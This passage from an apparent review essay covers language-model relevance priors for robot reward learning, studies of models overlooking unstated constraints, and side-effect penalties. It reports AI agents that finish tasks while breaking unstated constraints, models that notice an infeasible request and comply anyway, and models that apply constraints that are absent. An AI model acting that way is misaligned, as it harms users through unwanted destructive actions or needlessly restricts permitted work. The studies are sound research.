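| LLM-Lasso | 0% | 98% | 36% |
| Spike-and-slab without advice | 27% | 27% | 1.5% |
| Spike-and-slab with ratings | 20% | 41% | 3.4% |

The first column of percentages matters most for a crucial feature that the language model underrates. LLM-Lasso never included such a feature. At $\eta = 5$, its penalty on a feature rated 1 is 3,125 times its penalty on one rated 5, so even a strong effect may not overcome it. The sparsity prior lowers the chance of finding the feature by only about a quarter. The ordinary lasso, which doesn't use the language model's ratings, found it 90% of the time but also included about 70 distractors. That looks like a good trade-off if missing the feature would be disastrous.

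Skinner and colleagues also used unpublished hospital records, which the language model can't have seen, to predict kidney injury after heart surgery from more than 1,000 features. GPT-5.2's ratings reduced the spike-and-slab model's error in all five groups of patients, by 5% on average. They also raised the estimated probability that blood transfusions during the operation matter, from 2.5% to 60%, which is in line with medical research. Asking GPT-5.2 for probabilities instead of ratings made the spike-and-slab model's predictions worse in every group. Language models seem to be better at ranking features by relevance than at judging how many are relevant.

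### Keep, flatten or shrink

A robot that has already received some demonstrations can combine the language model's judgement with a diagnosis of what the demonstrations taught. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues start from what the demonstrations imply about the weights and summarise it as a Gaussian distribution. GPT-5.2 first picks out the features it considers irrelevant. A test of how widely the demonstrations vary then divides the rest into features that the owner taught well and features that she neglected. The new prior treats the three groups differently:

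- **Keep.** For well-taught features, the prior keeps the estimates from the demonstrations.
- **Flatten.** For neglected features, it discards those estimates and treats every value of the weight as equally plausible, within an overall limit on the size of the weights.
- **Shrink.** For irrelevant features, it centres the weight on zero with a precision of $\lambda_i = c_i\tilde\tau$.

Precision is one divided by the variance, so a higher precision means a stronger pull towards zero. $\tilde\tau$ is the median precision among the well-taught features, and $c_i$ is the share of GPT-5.2's ten answers that called the feature irrelevant. If $\tilde\tau$ is 25, the weight has a standard deviation of 0.2 when all ten answers call the feature irrelevant, and 0.26 when six do. So a narrow majority pulls the weight towards zero nearly as strongly as a unanimous vote, but if only four answers call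 the feature irrelevant, its weight isn't pulled towards zero at all. A prior that varied smoothly with the votes would make better use of the language model's uncertainty.

The robot then asks the owner to choose between pairs of trips, picking each pair to reveal as much as possible about the weights. Since the prior is wide only for neglected features, most questions are about those. Across 20 simulated set-ups in two scenes, the learned reward did 13.0% better than the standard method's after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. In a kitchen test with a real arm carrying a knife, the standard method's best paths went substantially closer than the new method's did to a cat neglected during teaching.

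However, a mistaken judgement of irrelevance tends to go uncorrected. The prior puts the feature's weight near zero with high confidence, so the robot expects to learn little from asking about the feature and seldom does. In one version, the robot also tells the owner which neglected features to focus on, and then assumes that her answer reflects only those. Under that assumption, no answer can restore the weight of a feature that GPT-5.2 has judged irrelevant.

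Twelve people tried the method in the coffee scene, answering ten questions in each of two tasks. The three-block prior and naming the neglected feature each improved the learned reward significantly, by about the same amount, and the two together did better than either alone. Naming the feature also lowered participants' reported workload from about 25 points out of 100 to about 17, though some disliked it because they wanted to balance the features themselves.

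Merker and colleagues supplied the true partition in every condition of the study, so it measures how much the prior helps when GPT-5.2 and the variance test are both entirely right. It doesn't test mistaken relevance judgements. The simulations did rely on GPT-5.2's own judgements, but these were easy. In the coffee scene, GPT-5.2 read that the cup was fragile and that a human was right next to the table, then had to distinguish the four features the owner cares about from distances to objects such as an apple and a fork.

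### Masks from spoken instructions

The relevant features can also change from one request to the next. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang and colleagues give GPT-4o an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and a description of the 19 numbers that make up the robot's view of the scene. GPT-4o returns a *mask*, a list with $m_j = 1$ for each number that matters to the instruction and $m_j = 0$ for each one that doesn't. During training, the method adds random noise to one supposedly irrelevant number at a time and penalises the reward $r$ for changing:

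$$\text{loss} = \text{misfit to the demonstrations} + \lambda\sum_j (1-m_j)\,\bigl|r(s^{(j)}) - r(s)\bigr|$$

Here $s$ is the state of the scene and $s^{(j)}$ is the same state with noise added to the $j$th number. If moving the person changes the reward for an instruction about the laptop, the loss goes up. Because the mask adds a penalty rather than deleting features, strong evidence in the demonstrations can still outweigh a wrong mask.

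In simulation, a method that received the same instructions but no masks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match the method with masks. The researchers then collected 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm and measured how far the path each learned reward scored highest fell short of the best path. Compared with using no masks, perfect masks reduced this shortfall by 59.4%, and masks written by GPT-4o reduced it by 44.8%. GPT-4o's mistakes therefore lost about a quarter of the possible benefit.

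People also give vague instructions, such as "Stay away" or just "Table". For these, GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and works out what the person was probably avoiding or approaching. It produced the right instruction 76.4% of the time. The table shows how accurate the resulting masks were:

| Instruction | Relevant numbers that the mask kept | Kept numbers that were relevant |
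|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 78.9% |
| Vague | 91.0% | 53.1% |
| Vague, then clarified by GPT-5 | 88.2% | 70.5% |

Hwang and colleagues count clarification as an improvement because it raises a score that combines the two columns, and it did improve the learned rewards. But the combined score gives equal weight to keeping a distractor and losing a relevant number, and losing a relevant number is usually the worse mistake. Clarification did not reduce those losses and may have slightly increased them, although the difference is small enough to be chance.

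The 100% for clear instructions also depends on an assumption in these experiments, that an instruction mentions everything the simulated person cares about. Under that assumption, a mask that hides the human during "Stay away from the laptop" is correct by definition. A real owner who says this still expects the robot not to pour coffee on anybody. This is an *unstated constraint*, a requirement that a person expects others to respect but doesn't mention. Training with the mask would push the reward towards leaving this constraint out.

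### How good the judgements are

The least flattering evidence comes from Memar, Wang and Agah (2026), in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?* They compared language models with standard statistical selectors on six datasets, including ones about housing, student grades and Parkinson's disease. The language models saw each feature's name and summary statistics, such as its average and range. The statistical selectors also saw the outcomes. The same type of predictor then used whichever features each selector had kept:

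| What chose the features | Share kept | Classification (AUC) | Regression ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so all features stayed | 100% | 0.909 | 0.701 |
| A statistical selector (XGBoost importance) | 33% | 0.890 | 0.646 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 30% | 0.819 | 0.571 |
| The same Qwen after training on this task | 33% | 0.799 | 0.596 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 61% | 0.878 | 0.682 |

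$R^2$ is the share of the variation in the outcome that a predictor accounts for. With about the same number of features, the small language model did clearly worse than the statistical selector, and extra training didn't reliably help. The larger model came much closer, but it kept nearly twice as many features. All the language models are old and small by current standards, and no dataset had more than 100 features, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do now. Keeping every feature (the top row) worked about as well as any selector, which supports the advice to err on the side of a longer list when there is enough data.

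Memar and colleagues also tested how much the feature names contribute. Replacing them with meaningless labels, while holding the number of selected features fixed, lowered the small model's $R^2$ on the Parkinson's data from 0.712 to 0.296. Attaching the names to the wrong columns of the housing data lowered it from 0.886 to 0.542. The model still chose many of the same names, so it selected none of the columns it had chosen before.

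A milder version of this mistake can easily happen on a robot, because the language model judges a feature's name while the robot uses the measurement behind it. In the kitchen test by Merker and colleagues, the "stove" feature measured the distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the knife could pass near the stove's edge and still be recorded as well away from it. A language model that rates "distance to the stove" as relevant is right about the name, but the measurement only loosely matches what people mean by it.

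*Learning When to Trust LLM Priors* (Zhang, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) addresses whether a language model's relevance scores help a learner that already has some data, which comparing the scores against data doesn't settle. Its method, Statsformer, builds on LLM-Lasso. It trains several kinds of predictor, each at several levels of trust in the scores, always including a version that ignores them. For the lasso, a feature with score $v_j$ gets a penalty proportional to $v_j^{-\alpha}$, where the trust level $\alpha$ is 0, 1 or 2. Each version predicts data it wasn't trained on, and the method then finds the weighted average of the versions that best predicts those data.

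Zhang and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, this average does no worse than the best possible mixture of the versions, apart from an error that shrinks as data accumulate. Since the mixture can consist entirely of versions that ignore the scores, bad scores can do only limited damage to average accuracy. They tested this by reversing the scores, so that the least relevant features were rated the most relevant, and the results were about the same as without scores.

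With relevance scores from OpenAI's o3, the error rate fell by less than 5% on seven of the eight datasets and by 26% on the eighth, a leukaemia dataset with 1,000 features and only 189 patients. Simulations with perfect scores showed the same pattern, with large gains when features far outnumbered observations and almost none with 500 observations of 30 features. A robot with thousands of inputs and a handful of lessons is in the first situation, where the scores help most. Larger and newer language models mostly gave bigger gains.

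### One level of trust for every feature

Statsformer and the sparsity prior share a weakness. Both set one level of trust in the language model for the whole list of features, and nearly all the evidence for that level comes from features that vary often. Suppose a language model rates the laptop, the tilt of the mug and most other features correctly, but wrongly gives the infant a 1. The data confirm the correct ratings, so $\eta$ rises and the infant's prior probability falls, even though the evidence for trusting the language model came from features like the laptop.

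In the earlier example, each comparison that involves an infant multiplies the odds that infants matter by 1.5. At $\eta = 0$, where the prior probability is 2%, ten such comparisons bring the odds to at least even. At $\eta = 5$ it takes 20, and at $\eta = 10$ it takes 40. If one comparison in a thousand involves an infant, that means about 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 comparisons in total.

Conversely, an owner with unusual tastes may contradict most of the language model's ratings. Then $\eta$ falls to zero, and the prior loses a correct warning about infants along with the bad guesses about her tastes.

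Testing on held-back data doesn't help here. If those data contain no infants, they can't distinguish a learner that uses the language model's rating of infants from one that doesn't. The guarantee from Zhang and colleagues still holds, but it covers average error on data like the training data, so it offers no protection when the robot enters a home with a child. More generally, data are most useful for checking a language model's advice about features that vary often, and a learner could have found out about those without advice. A designer could limit the damage by setting a minimum prior probability for any feature that the data hardly test, but this would let in more distractors.

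### Predicting an outcome is different from valuing it

Most of these tests are about which features help to predict a number, such as a house price or a change in kidney function. A relevance prior for human preferences has to identify the features people care about, which can be very different. In the kidney study, for example, the hospital records include how many times staff ordered each medical test. That count may predict kidney injury, because doctors order more tests for patients they are worried about. Skinner and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to give such counts a low rating unless it strongly believed that they signalled imminent injury. But ordering fewer tests wouldn't make anybody healthier, and a system that treated the count as something people value would try to reduce testing.

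The prompt also told GPT-5.2 to give low ratings to features that mostly duplicate others. This can be a serious mistake when learning preferences, although it makes sense for prediction, because two measurements that rise and fall together carry the same information. If the apple always lies beside the laptop, a learner can ignore either one and still predict the owner's choices equally well. But if it ignores the laptop, it will carry coffee over the keyboard as soon as somebody moves the apple. A feature that never varies also has no predictive value, however much people care about it.

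The wording of the question is especially important with preference data. A language model with accurate information about people should answer yes if asked whether length helps to predict which of two chatbot responses they will choose. It should answer differently if asked whether length makes a response better.

In the robotics studies, researchers do ask the language model about what people want. Merker and colleagues ask what "a typical human would consider necessary", and Hwang and colleagues ask what matters for carrying out an instruction. But their lists contain eight features and 19 numbers, whereas the prediction studies use lists of up to about 1,500. None of these studies tests a language model's judgement of which features people value in a list of hundreds, where a prior would be most useful.

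### The right features in the wrong form

A robot can know that a feature matters without knowing what to do about it. Even if a language model rates "distance to the infant" a 5, the sparsity prior's slab is centred on zero, so the average weight stays at zero until data arrive. The three-block prior also gives the robot no indication of what to do about a neglected feature until the owner answers a question about it.

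One remedy is to ask the language model for a verdict as well. A second version of LMPriors, for systems that learn by trial and error, describes a situation and an action to GPT-3 and asks whether the action is good or bad. It then changes the reward to

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + P(\text{good}) - P(\text{bad})$$

This supplies the direction that a relevance rating lacks. But the added term always lies between −1 and 1, so scalding a child and scratching a table could lower the reward by the same amount. The designer still has to find out how much worse the scalding is.

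The way features combine can also go wrong. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, gave GPT-5 the program code for a simulated two-legged walker, without the reward, and asked it to write one. GPT-5 picked the right three features, which were forward speed, an upright torso and the height of the torso. The true reward multiplies a score for posture by a score for speed. GPT-5 added them up instead:

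$$1.0 \times \text{speed score} + 0.5 \times \text{upright score} + 0.5 \times \text{height score}$$

A walker that stands still gets both posture scores in full, which gives it half of GPT-5's maximum reward of 2. Under the true reward, standing still earns only a sixth of the maximum. GPT-5's speed score is nearly flat at low speeds. Going from a standstill to 0.2 metres per second, a fifth of the target, adds less than 0.01 to GPT-5's reward but doubles the true reward. So a beginner trained on GPT-5's reward learns to stand and gains almost nothing by taking a step. GPT-5's reward also penalises walking faster than the target, which the true reward doesn't.

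GPT-5 would have received full marks here on a test of relevance alone. Its error could matter a good deal for human values if some of them also combine by multiplication, because a learner that uses the standard weighted sum would make the same error by default.

Cao and colleagues repair such errors by keeping the prior reward fixed and adding a correction learned from comparisons. This works well even with poor priors. When they reversed the sign of a hand-written prior for pressing a button, the robot still learned to succeed every time. In the arm tasks where the robot could observe the objects' positions directly, GPT-5's rewards were the best of the three kinds of prior tested. In the walking tasks, the robots learned more slowly with GPT-5's rewards than with a one-line rule that rewarded only staying upright, because the correction first had to cancel their reward for standing still.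 To cancel it for the two-legged walker, a simulated teacher supplied 500 comparisons, all showing the robot walking or failing to walk.

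## Where language models overlook what matters

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car washed. All four recommended walking, which would leave the dirty car at home. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, then put the question to each of 53 models ten times. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only five answered correctly across the repeats.

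The need to bring the car is an unstated constraint that a chatbot will usually explain if asked. Methods that build a relevance prior from a language model name the features in the prompt, but a robot that takes ordinary instructions needs a model that can identify relevant features without being given them.

### Distance against purpose

Li and colleagues studied seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. This let them calculate the exact probability of each answer and combine the two into a score:

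$$s = \log P(\text{walk}) - \log P(\text{drive})$$

With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models had positive scores, meaning they preferred walking, in all six wordings of the question. The researchers added two similar errands, filling the tank at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre. Across all three errands, those six models together got 9 of 108 prompts right. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18 right.

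To find out what drove the answers, they varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a control, they did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense nearby and driving makes sense far away. If the need for the car settled the matter, the car-wash score would stay below zero at every distance. Instead, it followed the coffee score:

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

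In all seven models, the two scores fell with distance in much the same way. Within each model, the errand shifted the car-wash score towards driving by a roughly constant amount, which ranged from 2.0 to 10.1 across models. So the models treated the errand as just one more consideration to weigh against the distance. The six that failed didn't switch to driving until the car wash was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away.

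GPT-OSS-120B works the same way. It got the car-wash question right because it had little preference for walking to begin with. Even for coffee 10 metres away, its score was only 0.9, a 71% chance of recommending a walk. The car-wash errand lowered its scores by about 2.5, which reduces that chance to about 17%.

These are snap judgements, since the researchers measured the answer before the model could write out any reasoning. In a broader test, 14 models wrote their own answers to 142 everyday problems with hidden constraints and got 84.2% right on average. GPT-OSS-120B, the one model that had passed the car-wash test, came last. The models did worst on problems where an object had to be at the destination, as the car does at the car wash. They got 61.5% of these right, and about 82% or more of every other type, such as problems where a shop doesn't offer the service someone needs.

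### Constraints that aren't there

A model may answer "drive" because it inferred that the car has to be there, or just because it tends to choose driving. To tell these explanations apart, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions called CORE-100. A hidden constraint applies in one version of each pair, and a small edit removes it in the other. One pair differs by a single word, "couch" or "lamp". A couch is too heavy to carry, so the edit reverses the action people prefer. Five human raters judged every version, and the researchers kept only pairs on which the raters largely agreed.

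The table shows how often some of the ten models chose the action that the constraint calls for:

| | Constraint applies | Constraint removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models applied an absent constraint more often than they missed a real one. As in the coffee robot example, this means they treated distractors as relevant more often than relevant features as irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but in 19 of the 100 pairs it usually acted as if the constraint were still there after the edit removed it.

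The last column weights both errors equally, though missing a constraint is usually the worse mistake. If a missed constraint is weighted twenty times as heavily as a needless one, Claude Opus 4.6 moves from fourth to first among the ten models. A designer who wants a cautious relevance prior may therefore prefer a model with a lower paired score.

This kind of caution still fails on car-wash problems, in which an object has to be at the destination. The ten models respected that constraint only 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for other types of constraint. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models recommended driving in an average of only 46% of their answers, although the car has to be there.

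### Knowing, recalling and acting

A model that recommends walking to a car wash may never have learned that the car has to be there. It may have learned this but fail to recall it while answering. Or it may recall this fact and recommend walking anyway. Each failure needs a different remedy, and teaching the model more facts would help only with the first.

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) separated some of these possibilities by testing one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model failed the car-wash question in all 20 trials when it had no other instructions. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, the model corrected itself 95% of the time. That follow-up nearly gives the answer away, so the corrections are only modest evidence that the model already had the knowledge.

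In another condition, the prompt described the owner's car and said it was parked in the driveway, and the model got 30% right. In a third, the prompt gave no facts about the car but told the model to state the situation and the task before recommending an action, and it got 85% right (17 of 20). The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes, and as getting the person there in all three failures. The difficulty therefore seems to be mostly recall, because the model answered correctly whenever it had written down that the car had to get there.

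A model that recalls the relevant fact can still recommend the wrong action. A follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), reports that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 when given the same short prompt. When Jo placed the same instructions inside the much longer prompt of an interview-coaching app, accuracy fell to between 0% and 30%, depending on the user profile in the prompt. The app's prompt included the instruction "lead with specifics", which apparently led the model to answer before reasoning. One response began by recommending a walk, then explained that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. A person reading the whole response could work out the right answer, but a robot that acted on the first line would already have started the wrong action.

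### Noticing a trap and falling into it

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, the largest test of the gap between recalling a fact and acting on it. SaliTrap contains 1,145 requests that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request includes numbers, like costs or distances, that could distract a model into doing a calculation. To pass, the model has to point out the problem and refuse to produce a plan that ignores it.

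The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight of the models did so less than 30% of the time. Models did worse on requests that contained more numbers. Wu and colleagues tested candidate requests on a strong model, rewrote the ones where it avoided the trap, and kept those that made it fail, so these results don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use.

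The comparison between models is more useful than the overall rates:

| Model | Avoided the trap | Noticed it but complied | Never raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 59.7% |

GLM-5.1 overlooked slightly fewer traps than Claude Opus 4.7 but avoided only half as many, because it usually complied with the request after noticing the problem. A test that only checked whether models could spot the problem would give the two similar scores.

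Wu and colleagues then retested four of the models on the cases where the model had noticed a trap but complied anyway. They tried three prompts: one with a mild hint to check whether the request was feasible, one that pointed out the trap, and one that asked only about the underlying fact. All four models gave a sound answer more than 90% of the time with the second and third prompts. Two of them also did so with the mild hint.

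They conclude that models have the necessary common sense but the framing of the task suppresses it. That is convincing for these cases, but the models had already mentioned the problem in all of them, so there was little doubt that they had the knowledge. The test doesn't cover the answers in the last column of the table, which make up more than half of some models' answers. Those failures could come from ignorance or poor recall.

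A one-paragraph instruction to check feasibility first also raised the avoidance rate substantially in the two models tested. But every request in SaliTrap contains a trap, so an instruction that made a model treat every request as a trap would score just as well. Only one of twelve combinations of prompt and model clearly improved results on the paired questions from Li and colleagues, where treating a question as a trap is wrong half the time, and that improvement was small. Another prompt told models to imagine that the most prominent resource in the question was missing, and it made DeepSeek-R1 apply constraints that weren't there 31 percentage points more often.

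### Agents that act on a request

An overlooked constraint does more damage when the model acts as an agent, with tools that change files or settings. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests for overlooked constraints in 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone. In one example, the user says "Delete old documents to free up space". Deleting the biggest old files would free the most space, but it could destroy work that exists nowhere else. The user expects the agent to spare active projects and files without a backup, but doesn't think to say so. A typical scoring rule for such a case requires the agent to check the backup status before deleting anything.

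The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, satisfied every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. It met 72.7% of the individual requirements on average, so in many of its failures it missed only a few. As with SaliTrap, these rates don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers discarded any scenario that all their leading models passed. They also discarded scenarios that none of those models passed, so the remaining ones are less likely to be impossible.

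Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partly successful attempts in which the agent could have found the information it needed. Agents often acted without investigating first, for example by changing a setting without checking the calendar for conflicts. An agent has little reason to look up the backup status unless it already suspects that backups matter. The relevance prior therefore affects which facts an agent collects as well as how it weighs them.

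Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, compared agents on the same tasks with and without the constraints written down. They adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting up folder permissions, and ran them with five models and four harnesses (a harness is the software that supplies a model with context and runs its tools). Each task had a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were vague or missing. With three repeats, that came to 20,160 runs. These are the results for constraints:

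| Constraints in the instructions | Finished the task | Respected the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents almost always respected the constraints when the instructions stated them. When the instructions left them out, agents finished just as many tasks but broke at least one constraint in every task they finished. Someone who looked only at the finished work could easily miss the difference.

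The 4.7% overstates the agents' lack of common sense, because the scoring holds them to rules that nobody told them about. In one scheduling task, the researchers removed a ban on accessing certain information from the instructions. A careful human assistant might stay away from a file of passwords without being told, but couldn't guess that a particular user profile was off limits. Without scores for people given the same incomplete instructions, nobody can tell how many violations were avoidable. The experiment still shows that the agents depended heavily on written rules. They also seldom asked about missing rules, and Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions the agents did ask would have raised the success rate only from zero to 3.2%.

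### Advice that people can't follow

For some people, the unstated constraint is that the usual sources of help are closed or dangerous. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 messages from fictional people in such situations, set in more than 80 regions and based on reports by the United Nations and human rights groups. The messages only hint at the constraint. In one, a girl in Afghanistan, where girls over twelve may not attend secondary school, watches her twin brother leave for school each morning. People familiar with the regions checked 200 of the messages and recognised the situation in 94.5% of them.

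A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored the advice of 15 models from 1 to 5 on several scales. One measures whether the answer shows an understanding of the person's situation, and another measures whether the person could actually do what it recommends. Two more rate how safe the advice is, physically and socially. Higher is better on all of them:

| Model | Understanding | Usable advice | Physical safety | Social safety |
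|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 4.41 | 4.17 | 3.48 | 2.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.15 | 3.63 | 2.99 | 2.73 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.09 | 3.60 | 3.08 | 2.62 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.07 | 3.02 | 2.89 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.72 | 2.75 | 2.73 | 2.45 |

Every model scored higher for understanding than for usable advice, by 24% on average. Iranmanesh and colleagues treat this as a gap between knowing and applying. The size of the gap is hard to interpret, because a 4 may be easier to earn for understanding than for usable advice. Comparing two models on the same scale avoids this problem. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash understood the situations about equally well, but the newer model's advice was much more usable, though it also graded its own answers. So models can differ considerably in how well they apply what they understand.

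Some of the unusable advice was dangerous. When a teenager in North Korea asked about a suspicious device, models recommended contacting the local authorities, which is sensible in most countries but could be disastrous there.

Most of the models in these studies date from the summer of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The result for GPT-6.1-Sol, a model from autumn 2026, suggests fast but uneven progress. Compared with GPT-5.5, it gained 1.42 points for usable advice and cut the gap between understanding and usable advice from 26% to 5%. Its score for social safety, which covers advice that could bring punishment from the person's family, employer or community, rose by only 0.23 and was still slightly below that of Claude Opus 4.8.

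### What people leave unsaid

One likely cause is the text that models learn from. Iranmanesh and colleagues cite the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers give only as much information as their listeners need. People therefore leave out what everyone takes for granted. They also write about unusual events more than ordinary ones, which researchers call *reporting bias*. Together, these habits could leave the most widely shared constraints underreported.

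In the cases anyone has checked, models can mostly answer direct questions about these constraints, which suggests that the shortage of text didn't keep them from learning the constraints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could explain why the car had to come along, and the four models that Wu and colleagues questioned a second time knew the relevant facts. The constraints in HearsayBench came from published reports, and the stronger models inferred most of them from hints.

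A weaker version of the explanation fits better. The fact may appear in text, but seldom alongside the decision it should settle. Many people have written that short trips are better on foot, but hardly anyone has written that they drove to the car wash because the car needed to be there. A model trained on this text would learn a strong link between short distances and walking, and only a weak one between going to the car wash and driving. Tang (2026) proposes much the same explanation in *BrainBench* for the results of a 100-question test of common sense. Eight models got only 40% right on questions with an unstated physical constraint, which was one of the two hardest of the test's 20 categories. One such question asks whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres away to have a boat repaired.

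This account would explain why the car-wash errand influences the answer without determining it, and why models do worst when an object has to be at the destination, which is perhaps the most obvious type of constraint and the one people have least reason to write down. But many of those questions also mention a short distance, which is an unusually strong misleading cue. Models in the broader test by Li and colleagues got 74% right when the misleading cue was nearness, compared with at least 83% for other cues such as low cost. When the researchers weakened the cue in 19 of the problems, accuracy rose from 70% to 84%. The failures could therefore come mainly from the strength of the cue, regardless of how often text mentions the constraint. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to count how often people write each constraint down and check whether models miss the rarer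 ones more often, which none of these studies does.

If reporting bias is the cause, its effect on a relevance prior is less worrying than the car wash example suggests. Newspapers and safety leaflets mention hot drinks that scald infants because such accidents are alarming, while hardly anyone writes that a mug should still contain the coffee when it arrives. A language model would then tend to overlook ordinary requirements more than rare disasters. The owner's own choices reveal less about rare disasters than about ordinary requirements, because the coffee could spill on every trip but an infant is at risk on almost none.

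## Acting while a feature's relevance is unsettled

Suppose a language model gives the coffee robot a 1% probability that its owner cares whether a box in the hall moves. Moving the box would save time worth 0.01 points of reward. Whether the 1% estimate affects the robot's behavior depends on how the robot plans.

### Why doubt alone doesn't protect a feature

The robot's prior for the weight on "the box has moved" might be −10 with probability 0.005, +10 with probability 0.005, and otherwise zero. The mean is then

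$$0.005 \times (-10) + 0.005 \times 10 + 0.99 \times 0 = 0$$

A planner that maximises expected reward will move the box, and would still do so if the two possible weights were −10,000 and +10,000. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Inverse Reward Design*: with uncertain weights, such a planner picks the same plan as one that is certain of the average weights, so the uncertainty has no effect.

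Now suppose harm is more likely than benefit, with probabilities of 0.009 and 0.001. The box still has a 1% chance of mattering, but the mean weight is −0.08, so the expected loss exceeds the gain of 0.01 and the robot leaves the box alone. A much smaller difference would have been enough, since the two options break even when the probability of harm is 0.0055 and the probability of benefit is 0.0045.

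The first planner is acting reasonably if moving the box really is as likely to please the owner as to annoy her. But designers seldom believe that. They usually centre the prior on zero because they have no view about direction, so the robot needs either evidence about direction or a more cautious rule than maximising expected reward.

### What the present state gives away

People have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to do harm than good. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turns this observation into a learning method. In its example, Alice sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. She has been walking around the room for some time without breaking the vase. If she didn't mind breaking it, she probably would have by now, so the robot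 infers that she does. Jeon and colleagues give the similar example of a spotless carpet next to a paved path, which suggests that people have deliberately kept off the carpet.

The robot treats the present state $s_0$ as data, and adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have produced it:

$$P(s_0 \mid w) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} P(\text{past} \mid w)$$

It assumes that Alice was noisily rational, looks for the weights that best explain the state, and adds them to the reward she stated.

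The longer a vase has stood intact, the stronger the evidence that its owner cares about it. Suppose an owner who doesn't care has a 2% chance of breaking it each day, and one who does care never breaks it. After 100 days with the vase intact, the odds that the owner cares have risen by a factor of 7.5, which takes a prior probability of 1% to 7%. After 300 days the factor is about 430 and the probability is 81%. Without asking the owner, a robot gets evidence both that she cares about the vase's condition and that she wants it intact.

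Shah and colleagues compared this method with three others in small grid worlds. The first follows only the stated reward, the second also penalizes any change in the features, and the third, relative reachability, also penalizes making other states harder to reach.

| What the robot should do | Stated reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Learning from the present state |
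|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare a vase that Alice could easily have broken | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spare a moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harvest apples without instructions | No | No | No | Yes |
| Give the train a battery, when the stated reward covers this | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Give the train a battery, when it doesn't | No | No | No | Yes |
| Spare a vase that Alice had no reason to go near | No | Yes | Yes | No |

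The robot penalized for any change broke the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. A designer who wants a robot to change nothing still has to decide which changes count, and that requires some view about which features are relevant.

The last row shows the method's main weakness. Alice's route never went near the second vase, so the fact that it was intact was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked through it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered routes that would have passed the vase, and it then avoided the vase. An infant's first visit raises the same problem, because the state of the house doesn't reflect anyone having taken care around that infant. Shah and colleagues also mention oxygen in the air, which people need but didn't put there, so the method wouldn't infer that they want it.

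The inferred weights can also include distractors. In the battery test, one battery was gone and the train was running. The robot concluded that Alice wanted the train to run, but also that she disliked batteries, because the evidence hardly distinguished the two explanations.

All these tests gave the robot hand-written features and a perfect model of how its world works. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced both with learned versions and reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot of an expert using it. This shows that a robot can learn what to do from a snapshot, but in the vase example the robot has to learn what to leave alone.

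### Penalising side effects without knowing what matters

A robot can also avoid many side effects without working out what people want. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) propose *attainable utility preservation*. This method gives the robot a set of extra goals, which can be arbitrary, and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them. Smashing a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves the vase. A robot that stays able to pursue many random goals will therefore probably be able to pursue the right one too.

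Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward the robot could still collect under extra goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards counting for less. Let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. The robot then maximises

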